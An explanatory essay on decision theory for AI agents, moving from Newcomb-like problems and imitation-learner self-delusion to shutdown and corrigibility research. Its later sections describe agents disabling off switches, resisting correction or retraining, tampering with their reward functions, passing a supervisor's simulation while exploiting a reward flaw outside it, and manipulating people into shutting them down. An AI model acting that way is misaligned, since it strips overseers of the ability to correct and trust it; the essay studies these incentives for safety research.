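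Hájek prefers to drop the ratio definition and treat conditional probabilities as basic, so that an agent can say what would follow from an act it gives no probability. This avoids the division by zero, but the agent's other beliefs then do little to constrain the answer, so "0 dollars" is as coherent as "10 dollars".

Actually acting at random helps the agent more than only believing that it might. Suppose the agent also has a device, independent of everything else, that makes it take each note 1% of the time. If the agent takes the 10, it is now most likely that the device made it do so and that the note is genuine. Its expected value for the 10 rises to about 9.2 dollars, so it chooses the 10.

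As with Kim and Lee's exploring agent, the random actions reduce the agent's earnings, here by about 5 cents a choice. A designer can make the random actions rarer, but unlikely possibilities such as tampering then affect the agent's estimates more when it conditions on an act it almost never performs. If the device forced each note only once in 100,000 choices, the agent in the example would value the 10 at about 1.1 dollars and go back to taking the 5.

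Random actions can also mislead an agent, because doing something by accident may have different results from doing it on purpose. Suppose the agent in the two-stage job starts only when its device makes it. It is unprepared for these jobs and finishes 20% of them. If it chose to start, it would prepare first and finish 95%. It correctly expects −2 conditional on starting, so it declines every job it is free to decline, although starting on purpose would be worth 9.25.

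## Are an agent's own actions evidence about the world?

An agent that assigns probabilities to its own actions can treat them as evidence about the world by conditioning on them, as evidential decision theory does, or ignore that evidence by intervening on them, as causal decision theory does. If it plans several steps ahead, it must also decide whether the actions it expects to take later are evidence about the world now.

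### Three theories for decisions over time

Everitt and colleagues extend the two theories to many steps and end up with three. Each values a policy one step at a time:

V(h) = Σₑ (probability of e) · ( u(e) + V(hae) )

where a is the action the policy prescribes after history h. The theories differ only in the probability they use:

- *Action-evidential* theory uses P(e | h, a), which conditions on the next action.
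- *Policy-evidential* theory uses P(e | h, a, π), which also conditions on everything the policy π would do later.
- *Causal* theory uses P(e | h, do(a)), which intervenes on the next action.

All three require a policy that the agent will still prefer when each later step arrives.

There could have been a fourth theory that intervenes on the whole policy, but Everitt and colleagues prove that it would be the same as the third. Conditioning on a later action is informative because the hidden state s influences that action. Intervening cuts this influence, so the later action can only affect what comes after it, and the next observation comes before it. Either way,

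P(e | h, do(a)) = P(e | h, do(π)) = Σₛ P(s | h) · P(e | s, h, a)

Conditioning on a whole policy seems to let an agent make rain less likely, given its plan, by planning to do something wildly out of character if it rains. Everitt and colleagues reply that the agent wouldn't carry out such a plan once it was raining, so the plan fails the requirement that the agent keep preferring its policy. The requirement doesn't rule out every strange plan, as the medical case below shows.

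### A contract, an open box and a medical test

Everitt and colleagues worked out what each kind of agent does in several problems:

| Problem | Conditions on next action | Conditions on whole policy | Intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb with a contract | Doesn't sign, takes one box | Doesn't sign, takes one box | Signs, takes one box |
| Newcomb with looking | Doesn't look, takes one box | Doesn't look, takes one box | Doesn't mind looking, takes both |
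| Toxoplasmosis | Doesn't pet the kitten | Doesn't pet the kitten | Pets the kitten |
| Toxoplasmosis with a doctor | Sees the doctor, doesn't pet | Doesn't see the doctor, doesn't pet | Sees the doctor, pets |

In the first problem, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. The fine exceeds the $1,000 it would gain by taking both, so an agent that signs will take one box. If it signs before the prediction, the predictor foresees this and fills the opaque box, and the agent ends up with $700,000. Everitt and colleagues' intervening agent starts out thinking the box is 50% likely to be full, so it expects only $501,000 from taking both boxes without a contract, and it signs. If the predictor had already made its forecast, the contract could no longer affect what was in the box, and the agent would refuse. The evidential agents refuse either way,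 since they expect $990,000 without the contract.

The intervening agent's 50% estimate is too optimistic. If it predicted its own behaviour accurately, it would know that it takes both boxes without a contract, and that the predictor has probably foreseen this. It would then expect only $11,000 without the contract, so the most it would pay to sign would be $989,000 rather than $499,000.

In the second problem, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. The intervening agent will take both boxes whatever it sees, so it doesn't care whether it looks. The evidential agents refuse to look, because once they see what is in the box, their choice is no further evidence about the contents, and they will take both. An agent that conditions on its next action expects $501,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it doesn't, so it would pay up to $489,000 to keep the box closed. The agent that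 conditions on its whole policy would pay up to $979,000. It would be content to look if it could then take one box whatever it saw, but it knows it would take both.

This result is awkward for conditioning because the information is free and the agent could ignore it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes a variant, *Transparent Newcomb*, in which the agent can't avoid looking. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second one only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing the million. None of the three kinds of agent would do so, so each will probably find the box empty. An updateless agent would take one box even after looking.

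Conditioning also does badly in the *toxoplasmosis problem*, which has the same structure as the smoking lesion. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Half the population has it, and 80% of infected people and 20% of healthy people pet a kitten when they meet one. Petting is worth 1 and illness −10. Conditioning gives an expected value of −7 for petting and −2 for refraining, so the evidential agents leave the kitten alone. Intervening gives −4 for petting and −5 for refraining, so the causal agent pets it.

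In the last problem, the agent can first see a doctor, who removes the parasite for a fee of 4. If it stays at home instead, it is certain to meet a kitten when healthy but has only a 20% chance of meeting one when infected. The agent that conditions on its whole policy notices that it would refuse to pet any kitten it met and takes this as a sign of health, which lowers its probability of infection from 50% to 35%. Its expected loss from illness is then about 3.5, less than the doctor's fee, so it stays at home. The agent that conditions only on its next action doesn't count this evidence until it meets a kitten. It expects to lose about 4.3 by staying at home, so it sees the doctor. The intervening agent also sees the doctor, because it expects to lose 4.4 by staying at home, even after counting the pleasure of petting.

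The policy-evidential agent skips treatment because of what it would do in a situation that may never arise. If half of these agents are infected regardless of what they plan, they lose an average of 5 by staying at home.

Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much its agents win. By that standard, intervening fails in the Newcomb problems and conditioning fails in the toxoplasmosis problems, so they conclude neither is the final answer.

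### When a model takes its own choice for an expert's

The case against conditioning is more practical for systems that learn by imitation. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told where the prize is and always opens that box. A model observes many games but not what the expert was told. It learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always wins.

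Now the model plays. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, in the proportions it learned. Suppose it picks box 1 and conditions on that choice:

P(prize in 1 | opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The model now assigns probability 1 to winning, as it would have if it had picked box 2, although its true chance is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. They illustrate it with an imaginary fast-food assistant that treats its own statements as information about the menu. The assistant announces cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that the menu is tacos, and announces cheeseburgers again the next time it is asked.

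The repair is to intervene. The expert's habits then drop out of the calculation:

P(prize in 1 | do(opens 1)) = P(prize in 1) = ½

Over several steps, the delusion can feed on itself. Suppose the expert is right only 90% of the time, and the model must choose repeatedly between the same two boxes before it sees inside either. After picking box 1 once, it thinks the prize is 90% likely to be there. It then has an 82% chance of picking box 1 again, and if it does, its confidence rises to 98.8%. Ortega and colleagues therefore have the model choose its next action from

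P(next action | do(past actions), observations)

so that it learns from the effects of its actions and never from the actions themselves. The model can do this by drawing a guess about the hidden state from its current beliefs and acting as the expert would if the guess were right. This is *Thompson sampling*, an established method of exploration, and it converges to the expert's behaviour under broad conditions.

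Everitt and colleagues' causal agent could still go wrong here, because it intervenes on an action only while considering it and afterwards conditions on it like anything else in its history. If it mistook the expert's habits for its own, it would value its chosen box at half the prize before choosing and at the whole prize just afterwards, before looking inside.

Ortega and colleagues add that conditioning on a goal, such as winning, causes a similar error. The model predicts that it will win, even though it still gives each box a 50% chance of being the one to open.

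Conditioning does no harm if the model has all the information the expert had, since the choice then carries no further information about the hidden state. Intervening, however, requires knowing what causes what. If someone placed the prize after the choice, in whichever box the player had picked, then the model should assign probability 1 to winning under do(opens 1). The same probabilities of actions and observations fit both this case and the one where the prize was placed before the choice. Everitt and colleagues similarly note that their causal agent's decisions depend on which uncertainties the designer assigns to the hidden state and which to chance in the environment. They know of no general rule for deciding this.

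### When a copy makes the same choice

The best case for conditioning is the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, in which an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. In Meulemans and colleagues' version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

An agent that conditions on its own action expects its copy to do the same thing, so it values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 1, and it cooperates. An agent that intervenes treats the copy's choice as fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 1 + 2p, so the agent defects. Two copies that condition therefore get 2 each, while two that intervene get 1 each.

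The copy doesn't have to be perfect. If the other player will match the agent's choice with probability m, whichever choice the agent makes, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2m and defecting has an expected payoff of 3 − 2m, so conditioning favours cooperation when m is above 75%.

Meulemans and colleagues' embedded agents can learn whether they are playing against a copy of themselves. In one example, two identical agents play repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each starts with some probability that its opponent is a copy and gives the rest to the opponent being unrelated. With the payoffs in this example, an agent cooperates once it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to be a copy.

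Suppose there is initially a 25% probability that an agent's opponent is a copy of it. Among unrelated opponents, 20% would defect for as long as the agent did. Of the rest, half of those still defecting would switch to cooperation in each round. Both agents defect at first. Each round of mutual defection is evidence that they are copies, raising the probability to 36%, 45% and then 53%. They cooperate from the fourth round on. If the initial probability were below about 17%, they would defect forever.

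In this example, an agent that mistakenly cooperates in the fourth round with an unrelated opponent that always defects loses only one point, getting 0 instead of 1. It then knows the other player isn't a copy and returns to defecting.

The result depends heavily on the initial probability. Meulemans and colleagues argue that it should be high because a world with two identical agents is simpler to describe, as the description needs to specify the agent only once.

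They also define when such behaviour is stable. In a *Nash equilibrium*, the standard concept in game theory, no player could do better by changing its policy while the others kept theirs. In an *embedded equilibrium*, no player expects to do better by changing its policy, given a shared account of how the others' behaviour would differ if it did. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each player may have its own account, as long as nothing that actually happens contradicts it. Mutual cooperation between twins can be an embedded equilibrium but is never a Nash equilibrium. If players can learn nothing about each other from their beliefs about themselves, the theory gives the Nash result.

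These accounts are hard to check. When both twins are certain to cooperate, ordinary conditioning cannot answer "what would my copy do if I defected?", because defection has a probability of zero. Meulemans and colleagues imagine a tiny probability ε that both twins defect together and let it shrink to zero. If one twin defects, the other then always does too, so cooperation is best. But one could equally imagine that each twin defects by accident, independently of the other. A twin that defected would then expect the other to cooperate and would expect a payoff of 3, so cooperation would not be an equilibrium. Both accounts fit a history in which the twins always cooperate.

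The problem is worse when agents must also learn the rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that *any* set of deterministic policies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. Their agents converge to approximate equilibria of a closely related kind, but we can predict little about their behavior from this unless we also know their initial beliefs.

Cooperation doesn't show that an agent treats its own actions as evidence, either. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary agent that has no beliefs about itself but suspects that its environment copies whatever it does. Like the embedded agents, it learns to cooperate, but it does so because it wrongly believes that its cooperation causes the other player's.

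### Which correlations apply to the agent itself

The frog game and the twin prisoner's dilemma both involve a common cause. In the frog game, the prize's location influences which box the expert opens and what is in it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the shared program influences both twins' choices. The cases differ because the shared program influences the action the agent is now taking, while the prize's location doesn't, since the model picked a box at random without knowing where the prize was.

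A model that described itself accurately would therefore assign a probability of 1/2 to opening box 1 wherever the prize was. Conditioning would then give the right answer:

P(prize in 1 | opens 1) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

The delusion arises because the model uses the expert's habits to predict its own actions. Treating those actions as interventions removes the error, but so does learning from games it can identify as its own. If half the games in its data were its own random attempts and it couldn't distinguish them from the expert's, it would predict a 75% chance of winning. If it could distinguish them, it would predict 50%, which is correct.

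This suggests that an agent can test a correlation before relying on it by checking whether it holds among actions that this agent chose in the way it is choosing now. The correlation between exact copies passes this test, but the one in the frog game does not.

The toxoplasmosis problem is harder to classify. If the parasite works by making the agent fond of cats, and the agent can feel that fondness before it decides, its decision gives it no further evidence about whether it is infected. Philosophers call this argument the *tickle defence* of evidential decision theory, and Neal's philosophy student illustrates it in Newcomb's problem. If the parasite instead disrupted the agent's reasoning in a way the agent couldn't detect, refusing to pet the kitten would be a sign of health.

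Everitt and colleagues stipulate that infected agents pet kittens 80% of the time and healthy ones 20%. But if every agent reasoned evidentially from those figures, they would all refuse to pet kittens, infected or not. Refusing would then not indicate health, and the figures would be false. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a similar tension between assuming that the agent follows a definite policy and giving it a model in which its actions are uncertain.

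None of this settles the philosophical dispute. A causal theorist can accept that twins nearly always choose alike and still say that defecting yields 1 more whatever the other twin does. An evidential agent with accurate beliefs about itself avoids the delusion in the frog game, so the game doesn't count against evidential decision theory itself. But it shows how easily a system trained on other people's behaviour could have inaccurate beliefs about itself. Functional decision theory gets both cases right by intervening on the shared program, provided the agent can tell which programs count as shared.

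### What reinforcement learners come to do

A designer might leave this question open and let an agent learn from experience which actions bring the most reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies *value-based* learners, which estimate the reward from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate, in environments where outcomes depend on the agent's policy as well as its action.

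Their version of Newcomb's problem has a predictor that reads the agent's policy but can't foresee its random choices. If the policy takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. A full box is worth 10 and the transparent box 5, so the average rewards are:

One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

The policy as a whole: 5 + 5p

The best policy always takes one box and earns 10. But taking both boxes pays 5 more whatever p is, so the learner takes both more and more often until p falls to zero and it earns 5.

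Bell and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it uses is the best one available, given that the agent has that policy. A value-based learner that keeps exploring, and whose estimates become accurate, can settle only on a ratifiable policy. Under any other policy, a different action would have a higher estimated value, and the learner would shift towards it. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. In a symmetric game against an opponent that draws its actions independently from the same policy, the ratifiable policies are those that form a Nash equilibrium. The learner can therefore settle only on defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

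The learner behaves like a causal agent here because its random choices break the correlation between its action and the prediction. If the predictor could foresee every action, including random ones, the learner would find a full box whenever it took one box, and would learn to take one. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary decision problem for a learner. A learner that stops exploring can also keep taking one box, because it no longer finds out that taking both would pay more.

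Some learners never settle on a policy. In *Death in Damascus*, Death reads the agent's policy and goes to the city where it expects the agent to be. Escaping is worth 10, and the only ratifiable policy is to choose between Damascus and Aleppo with equal probability. A learner that always favours whichever city currently looks better can't follow that policy, so it keeps switching. In experiments on a similar problem, learners did settle if their choices became less random slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which even these learners almost certainly never settle.

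Their practical example is self-driving cars. Human drivers cut in front of cars they know will give way. Suppose a company tests caution by randomly choosing each day whether a car drives cautiously or aggressively. Other drivers can't tell which style the car is using, so they treat it the same every day. Caution will therefore look better in the test than it turns out to be once everyone knows the cars are cautious.

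Learners that assign values to whole policies avoid this error. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier work usually found that such learners learn to choose the policy with the highest evidential value among those they consider. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. For small Newcomb-like problems, it implements an agent that plans for the worst case among the possibilities the agent considers.

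The source of the reward matters too. Oesterheld (2019) points out that when an agent tries to maximise a score from an overseer, the overseer's decision theory is involved as well as the agent's. Suppose the overseer in Newcomb's problem sees only the agent's choice and scores it by the money the overseer would expect the agent to get given that choice. Taking one box scores 990,000 and taking both scores 11,000. The choice causes the score, so even an agent that treats its action as an intervention takes one box. If the overseer instead looked inside the opaque box before scoring, taking both would score 1,000 more whatever the box held, and the agent's choice would depend on its own decision theory.

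### Language models on Newcomb-like questions

Language models learn from text that defends both answers to Newcomb's problem, and developers then train them further on various scores, so it is hard to predict from theory which answer they will favour. In 2024, Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues published a dataset to test this. It measures capability with questions whose answers decision theorists agree on, and attitude with questions that have no agreed answer. Attitudes varied widely between models, but the more capable models tended to lean towards evidential decision theory. This trend may not have continued in today's models, which are far more capable.

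*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measures how alike two models are by how often they give the same answer to a set of such questions, and reports that signals of similarity can induce models to cooperate. One question describes a prisoner's dilemma between two exact copies, where one chooses first but the other doesn't see the choice. Another asks whether someone about to play transparent Newcomb should buy and wear a sleep mask to avoid seeing what is in the boxes. Models that answered at random would agree about 34% of the time, so agreement on about 67% of the questions is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

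A high rate of agreement isn't enough to justify cooperation, even for an agent that conditions on its own choice. Suppose two models each cooperate 90% of the time, independently of each other. They agree 82% of the time, which is above the 75% threshold for twins. But one model's choice is no evidence about the other's, so with the payoffs above, cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.8 and defecting 2.8. To justify cooperation, the other model would have to be much more likely to cooperate when the first one does than when it defects.

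Multiple-choice answers also show only what a model recommends. A model could endorse cooperation between copies when answering a questionnaire and still defect when playing the game, particularly if its developers trained it with a method that rewards individual actions.

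## What each treatment implies for shutdown and correction

Stopping an agent changes what it does later, so its reasons to resist depend on what it assumes about its later actions. Suppose an agent is working towards a goal worth 10, and there is a 50% chance that an operator will interrupt it before it reaches the goal, leaving it with 0. The agent can first disable the switch the operator would use, which lowers its final value by 1.

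On the choice view, the agent plans as if it will carry out every later move it selects, so its plan always reaches the goal. It values leaving the switch alone at 10 and disabling it at 9, so it leaves the switch alone. On the prediction view, the agent accounts for the cases in which it will stop before reaching the goal. It then values leaving the switch alone at 5 and disabling it at 9, so it disables the switch.

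Suppose the goal is worth G, the chance of an interruption is p, and disabling the switch reduces the agent's utility by c. The forecasting agent disables the switch whenever pG is greater than c. In the example, that means whenever p is above 10%, so operators can't remove the motive just by interrupting somewhat less often.

The agent on the choice view leaves the switch alone because it wrongly expects to receive 10, when it receives 5 on average. It ignores only *overrides*, in which the action carried out differs from the one its policy selected. If it instead modeled the interruption as an outside event, like a door that jams half the time, it could not avoid the interruption by choosing different later moves. It would then compare 5 with 9 and disable the switch, like the agent on the prediction view.

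### Learning algorithms that ignore interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and an operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, outdoor work is worth only 0.5 on average. This gives the robot a reason to stay indoors, although its operators still want the boxes brought in.

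Their remedy first treats an interruption as an override, in which the operator's signal temporarily replaces the robot's policy with another one, such as "stop moving". The robot then needs a learning algorithm that the replacement doesn't bias. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if, however often operators have interrupted it, it eventually learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again.

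Whether an algorithm has this property depends on how it values the next step. After each action, Q-learning and Sarsa (another standard reinforcement learning method) both move their estimate of that action's value towards a target. With r for the reward, γ for the discount factor and s′ for the next state, the targets are:

Q-learning: r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action carried out

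Q-learning updates its estimates using the best next action, even if an operator is about to replace it, and Orseau and Armstrong prove that it is safely interruptible. Sarsa isn't, because it uses whatever action happens next, including the operator's. In one of their examples, an agent can get a reward of 0.9 per step on a route where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per step on a route where an operator can. With a discount factor of 0.5, the higher-reward route is worth 2 without interruptions. If the operator steps in at least half the time, it is worth at most 1.75, compared with 1.8 for the other route, so Sarsa learns to avoid it. *Safe Sarsa* fixes this by drawing the next action in its update from the agent's own policy, even when the operator has replaced the action.

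The proofs require a stop command that sometimes fails, because an operator who always stopped the agent at the same spot would prevent it from learning what lies beyond. Orseau and Armstrong therefore make the command more reliable over time. In one of their schedules, the chance of failure after t steps is c/log t, where c is a constant no greater than 1. If c is 1, the command still fails about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller c makes the command more reliable but gives the agent fewer chances to learn.

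An agent that ignores interruptions also won't prepare for them. Suppose operators will stop the agent at 2 a.m., and it could give up 1 unit of value beforehand to save results worth 6. If it plans as though nobody will stop it, it has no reason to save them. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions as an open problem and think they may need a completely different solution.

### The off switch and the whisky

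*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) describes two small test worlds that illustrate both sides of this assumption. In the off-switch world, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. Its shortest path crosses a cell where, half the time, a supervisor stops it for the rest of the episode. The agent can prevent this by taking a longer path over a button. In the other world, the agent earns 50 points for collecting gold and 5 for drinking a flask of whisky on the way, but after drinking the whisky, it moves mostly at random. A well-behaved agent would avoid both the button and the whisky.

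None of the algorithms they tested got both right. Rainbow, an agent based on Q-learning, ignored the button but drank the whisky. A version of Rainbow with Sarsa's update rule avoided the whisky. A2C, which learns from the results of its own current policy, pressed the button. (Leike and colleagues didn't run A2C on the whisky test, which depends on a kind of exploration that A2C doesn't use.)

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, explain this pattern with a *modified-action* model. It adds one function to the standard model of reinforcement learning: P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. Without overrides, this is just π(a | s). With overrides, the function can represent a supervisor's interruption, a faulty motor or damage the agent has done to itself. They trained four algorithms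 on slightly altered versions of the two worlds:

| Algorithm | How it values later steps | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | By the best action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | By an action drawn from its own policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | By the action carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | By the total reward of the whole policy | Yes | No |

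Virtual Sarsa uses the same rule as Safe Sarsa, and Empirical Sarsa uses the ordinary rule. Evolution strategies test whole policies and favour those that get the most reward, so they are closest to the policy view.

Leike and colleagues had suggested that an algorithm's behavior toward the switch depends on whether it learns the value of the policy it is following. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it learns this value and still behaves like Q-learning. It predicts the actions it will select later, but not overrides of them. An agent on the prediction view therefore has a motive to disable the switch only if its self-model includes overrides.

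Langlois and Everitt also prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if there were no overrides, provided they keep trying every action in every state. Empirical Sarsa has no such general guarantee, because in some problems its equations have no solution.

Q-learning produces both results because it values later steps as if it will carry out the actions it selects. That assumption is false near the off switch because of the supervisor, and after the whisky because of the agent's own random moves. Suppose that in the opening example a drink is worth 1 and makes the agent miss the goal half the time. On the choice view, the agent values drinking at 11 and abstaining at 10, so it drinks and receives 6 on average. An agent that predicts its random moves values drinking at 6, so it abstains.

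A designer can get both cases right by choosing what the agent records. If it records the action it carried out, the override doesn't affect Q-learning's estimates. If it records the action it selected, Q-learning treats the override as an unreliable feature of the world and learns to avoid it. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would then avoid the whisky. This works only if the override depends only on the state and what the policy selects there. Rainbow ignored the off switch only after its programmers made it learn from the action carried out instead of the one it had proposed. The designer has to know in advance which overrides are welcome, just as a designer using planning as inference has to decide which events belong to the policy and which to the dynamics.

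These results give little reassurance about agents built on language models. Developers often train such agents with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to raise its reward. One of these methods, A2C, disabled the switch. In a separate test, Langlois and Everitt found that another, REINFORCE, behaved differently from all four algorithms in the table, and they left the study of its behaviour for later work.

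### When operators change the goal

An interruption overrides some of an agent's actions, while retraining can change how it chooses all of them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study agents that can rewrite their own policy or goal at any step. They compare three kinds:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by whatever goal it will have then.
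- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present goal and assumes it will keep following its present policy.
- A *realistic* agent judges the future by its present goal and forecasts what its altered self will do.

In one example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command to replace its goal with one that gives every situation a perfect score. The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent thinks it will play the same chess either way, so it is indifferent and may make the change by accident. The realistic agent foresees that its altered self would stop trying to win, so it refuses.

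Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent changes itself only in ways that leave it acting as well as before, judged by its original goal, in every situation it actually reaches. But if the designers specified that goal badly and try to correct it, the agent will resist them. It may also rewrite itself so that it stops exploring, since exploration usually lowers the reward it expects.

The ignorant agent takes the choice view of its later actions, and the realistic agent takes the prediction view. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes the same comparison for agents whose reward function the user updates. In the paper's gridworld, the agent should push diamonds into a goal area, but its reward function wrongly rewards rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent walks past. The agent can also change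 the function by stepping on certain tiles.

A standard reinforcement learning agent changes its reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. The other two agents judge outcomes by their current reward function, so a correction makes them inconsistent over time. An agent that considers this inconsistency avoids the user, who would correct it, and collects rocks. An agent that ignores it neither seeks nor avoids the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds as intended.

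Suppose the rocks are worth 10 to the agent, the shortest path goes past the user, a detour lowers that value by 1, and a corrected agent would collect no rocks. The agent that considers its inconsistency values the shortest path at 0 and the detour at 9, so it takes the detour. The agent that ignores its inconsistency values the shortest path at 10 and the detour at 9, so it walks past the user.

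The good result depends on the reward function affecting the world only through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues note that if other people can read the function, an agent may change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

### The same forecast protects and resists

A realistic agent predicts what its altered self would do and judges that by what it wants now. This stops it from breaking itself, but also gives it a motive to resist correction, because it makes the same comparison whether a bug or an operator causes the change. According to Everitt and colleagues, the better design depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let users change it.

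A designer might have the agent ignore the effects of changes that come through one authorised channel, such as a digitally signed command, and forecast the effects of all other changes. The agent would then both avoid the whisky and accept retraining, but it would have no reason to guard the channel. If a thief stole the signing key, the agent would accept the thief's changes as readily as the operator's.

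### Would an agent bound to a policy accept correction?

An agent on the policy view compares whole policies at the start. If nothing else depends on which one it picks, "disable the switch" is worth 9 and "leave it alone" is worth 5, so it adopts the first. Its commitment to that policy doesn't help its operators, because keeping to it means resisting them.

The answer changes if operators examine the agent first and deploy it only if they expect it to accept shutdown. Suppose they detect a policy of resistance with probability d, and an agent they don't deploy gets 0. Then:

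Accept shutdown: 5

Resist shutdown: 9(1 − d)

Accepting is better when d is above 4/9, or about 44%. If the operators are right 99% of the time, resisting is worth only 0.09. As with Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent that recalculated after deployment would favour going back on the policy, by 9 to 5. A resolute or updateless agent would still leave the switch alone.

This acceptance is only as reliable as the operators' examination of the policy. A policy can contain exceptions, and the agent gains from exceptions in situations the operators don't check. In a simulated-oversight test by Langlois and Everitt, evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in the supervisor's simulation but exploited a flaw in the reward when outside the simulation. Operators who test only for resistance to shutdown may likewise deploy an agent that resists retraining.

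### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) requires a *corrigible* agent to tolerate or assist attempts to correct it, and not to manipulate or deceive its programmers. The agent should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including when it builds new agents. Happening to overlook its off switch is not enough to make an agent corrigible.

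Soares and colleagues study a simple version in three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. It pursues its ordinary goal if nobody presses the button, and gets a reward c for shutting down if someone does. In the opening example, leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c, and disabling it is still worth 9. The agent therefore disables the switch if c is below 8. If it can press its own button, it does so when c is above 10, because shutting down is then worth more than pursuing its ordinary goal. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might do harm on purpose to make its programmers press the button.

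The range of c that seems safe, between 8 and 10, narrows as the agent loses less by interfering. If disabling the switch lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1, the agent does it whenever c is below 9.8. Only c = 10 removes the incentive to interfere however small that loss is, because the agent then expects the same value whether or not someone presses the button.

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduces the idea of the same name with an example in which an AI is wired to explosives and a guard has a finger on the detonator. The AI has a reason to seize the detonator or control the guard unless it is indifferent to the explosion.

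Indifference doesn't make an agent fully corrigible. Arbital's *Utility indifference* says the AI should also want to preserve the switch. But at c = 10, an agent expects a utility of 10 whether or not the switch works, so it wouldn't give up even 0.1 to repair a broken one.

The right value of c, the utility the agent gets if the button is pressed, also depends on how the agent treats its later actions. Soares and colleagues set c at the most the agent could achieve if nobody pressed the button, which suits their agent because it always chooses its best final action. Suppose another agent forecasts that it will finish only 60% of its jobs, so working is worth 6 to it. With c still at 10, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8, and getting itself shut down is worth 10, so the agent would give up as much as 2 units of utility to make someone press the button.

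*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes making shutdown the agent's goal. An AI that worked out how to escape human control would then shut itself down, so the goal would act as a tripwire. One objection is that such an agent has a motive to manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein considers this problem less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

### Correction as information

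An agent could also treat a correction as evidence about a goal it already has. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that tries to maximise the reward its user intends, and learns what that is from the user's actions. It can predict its later behaviour without resisting correction, because it expects to serve the same goal better once it knows more. In the gridworld, it goes to the user as soon as possible.

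Such an agent accepts a correction only if it believes the correction is informative. Whether it believes this depends on assumptions its designer supplies, and if those are wrong, it may ignore a genuine correction. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that maximises people's internal satisfaction but doesn't know what satisfies them. It would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging people, because it is uncertain only about how to achieve its goal, even though its programmers would see the goal itself as a mistake.

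### Putting shutdown above everything else

Under *lexical priority*, an agent's second goal matters only when its options tie on the first. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes giving a shutdown instruction this kind of priority over the agent's other tasks, so that no amount of useful work could justify evading it.

The rule is clear for an instruction that has already arrived but harder to apply to instructions that may come later. If the priority covers those too, an agent that forecasts a one-in-a-million chance of disobeying one would give up any amount of useful work to reduce that chance, and might refuse to start. An agent that treats its future actions as choices would assume that it will obey and get on with its task, but it would see no value in a safeguard that made obedience more likely.

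### Thornley and incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a theorem, restated in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), that agents with apparently ordinary preferences will interfere with a shutdown button. The agent can press the button, leave it alone or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley assumes that the agent works backwards, predicting what it will choose, or get without choosing, at the next step, and that it doesn't care about tampering in itself. Given four further assumptions about its preferences, the agent will reliably prevent anyone from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects without a shutdown to what it expects with one, and will press the button itself if it has the opposite preference.

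The assumption about working backwards treats the agent's future actions as things to predict, including actions imposed by overrides. The theorem need not apply to Q-learning, because Q-learning leaves out what the agent will get from actions it doesn't choose.

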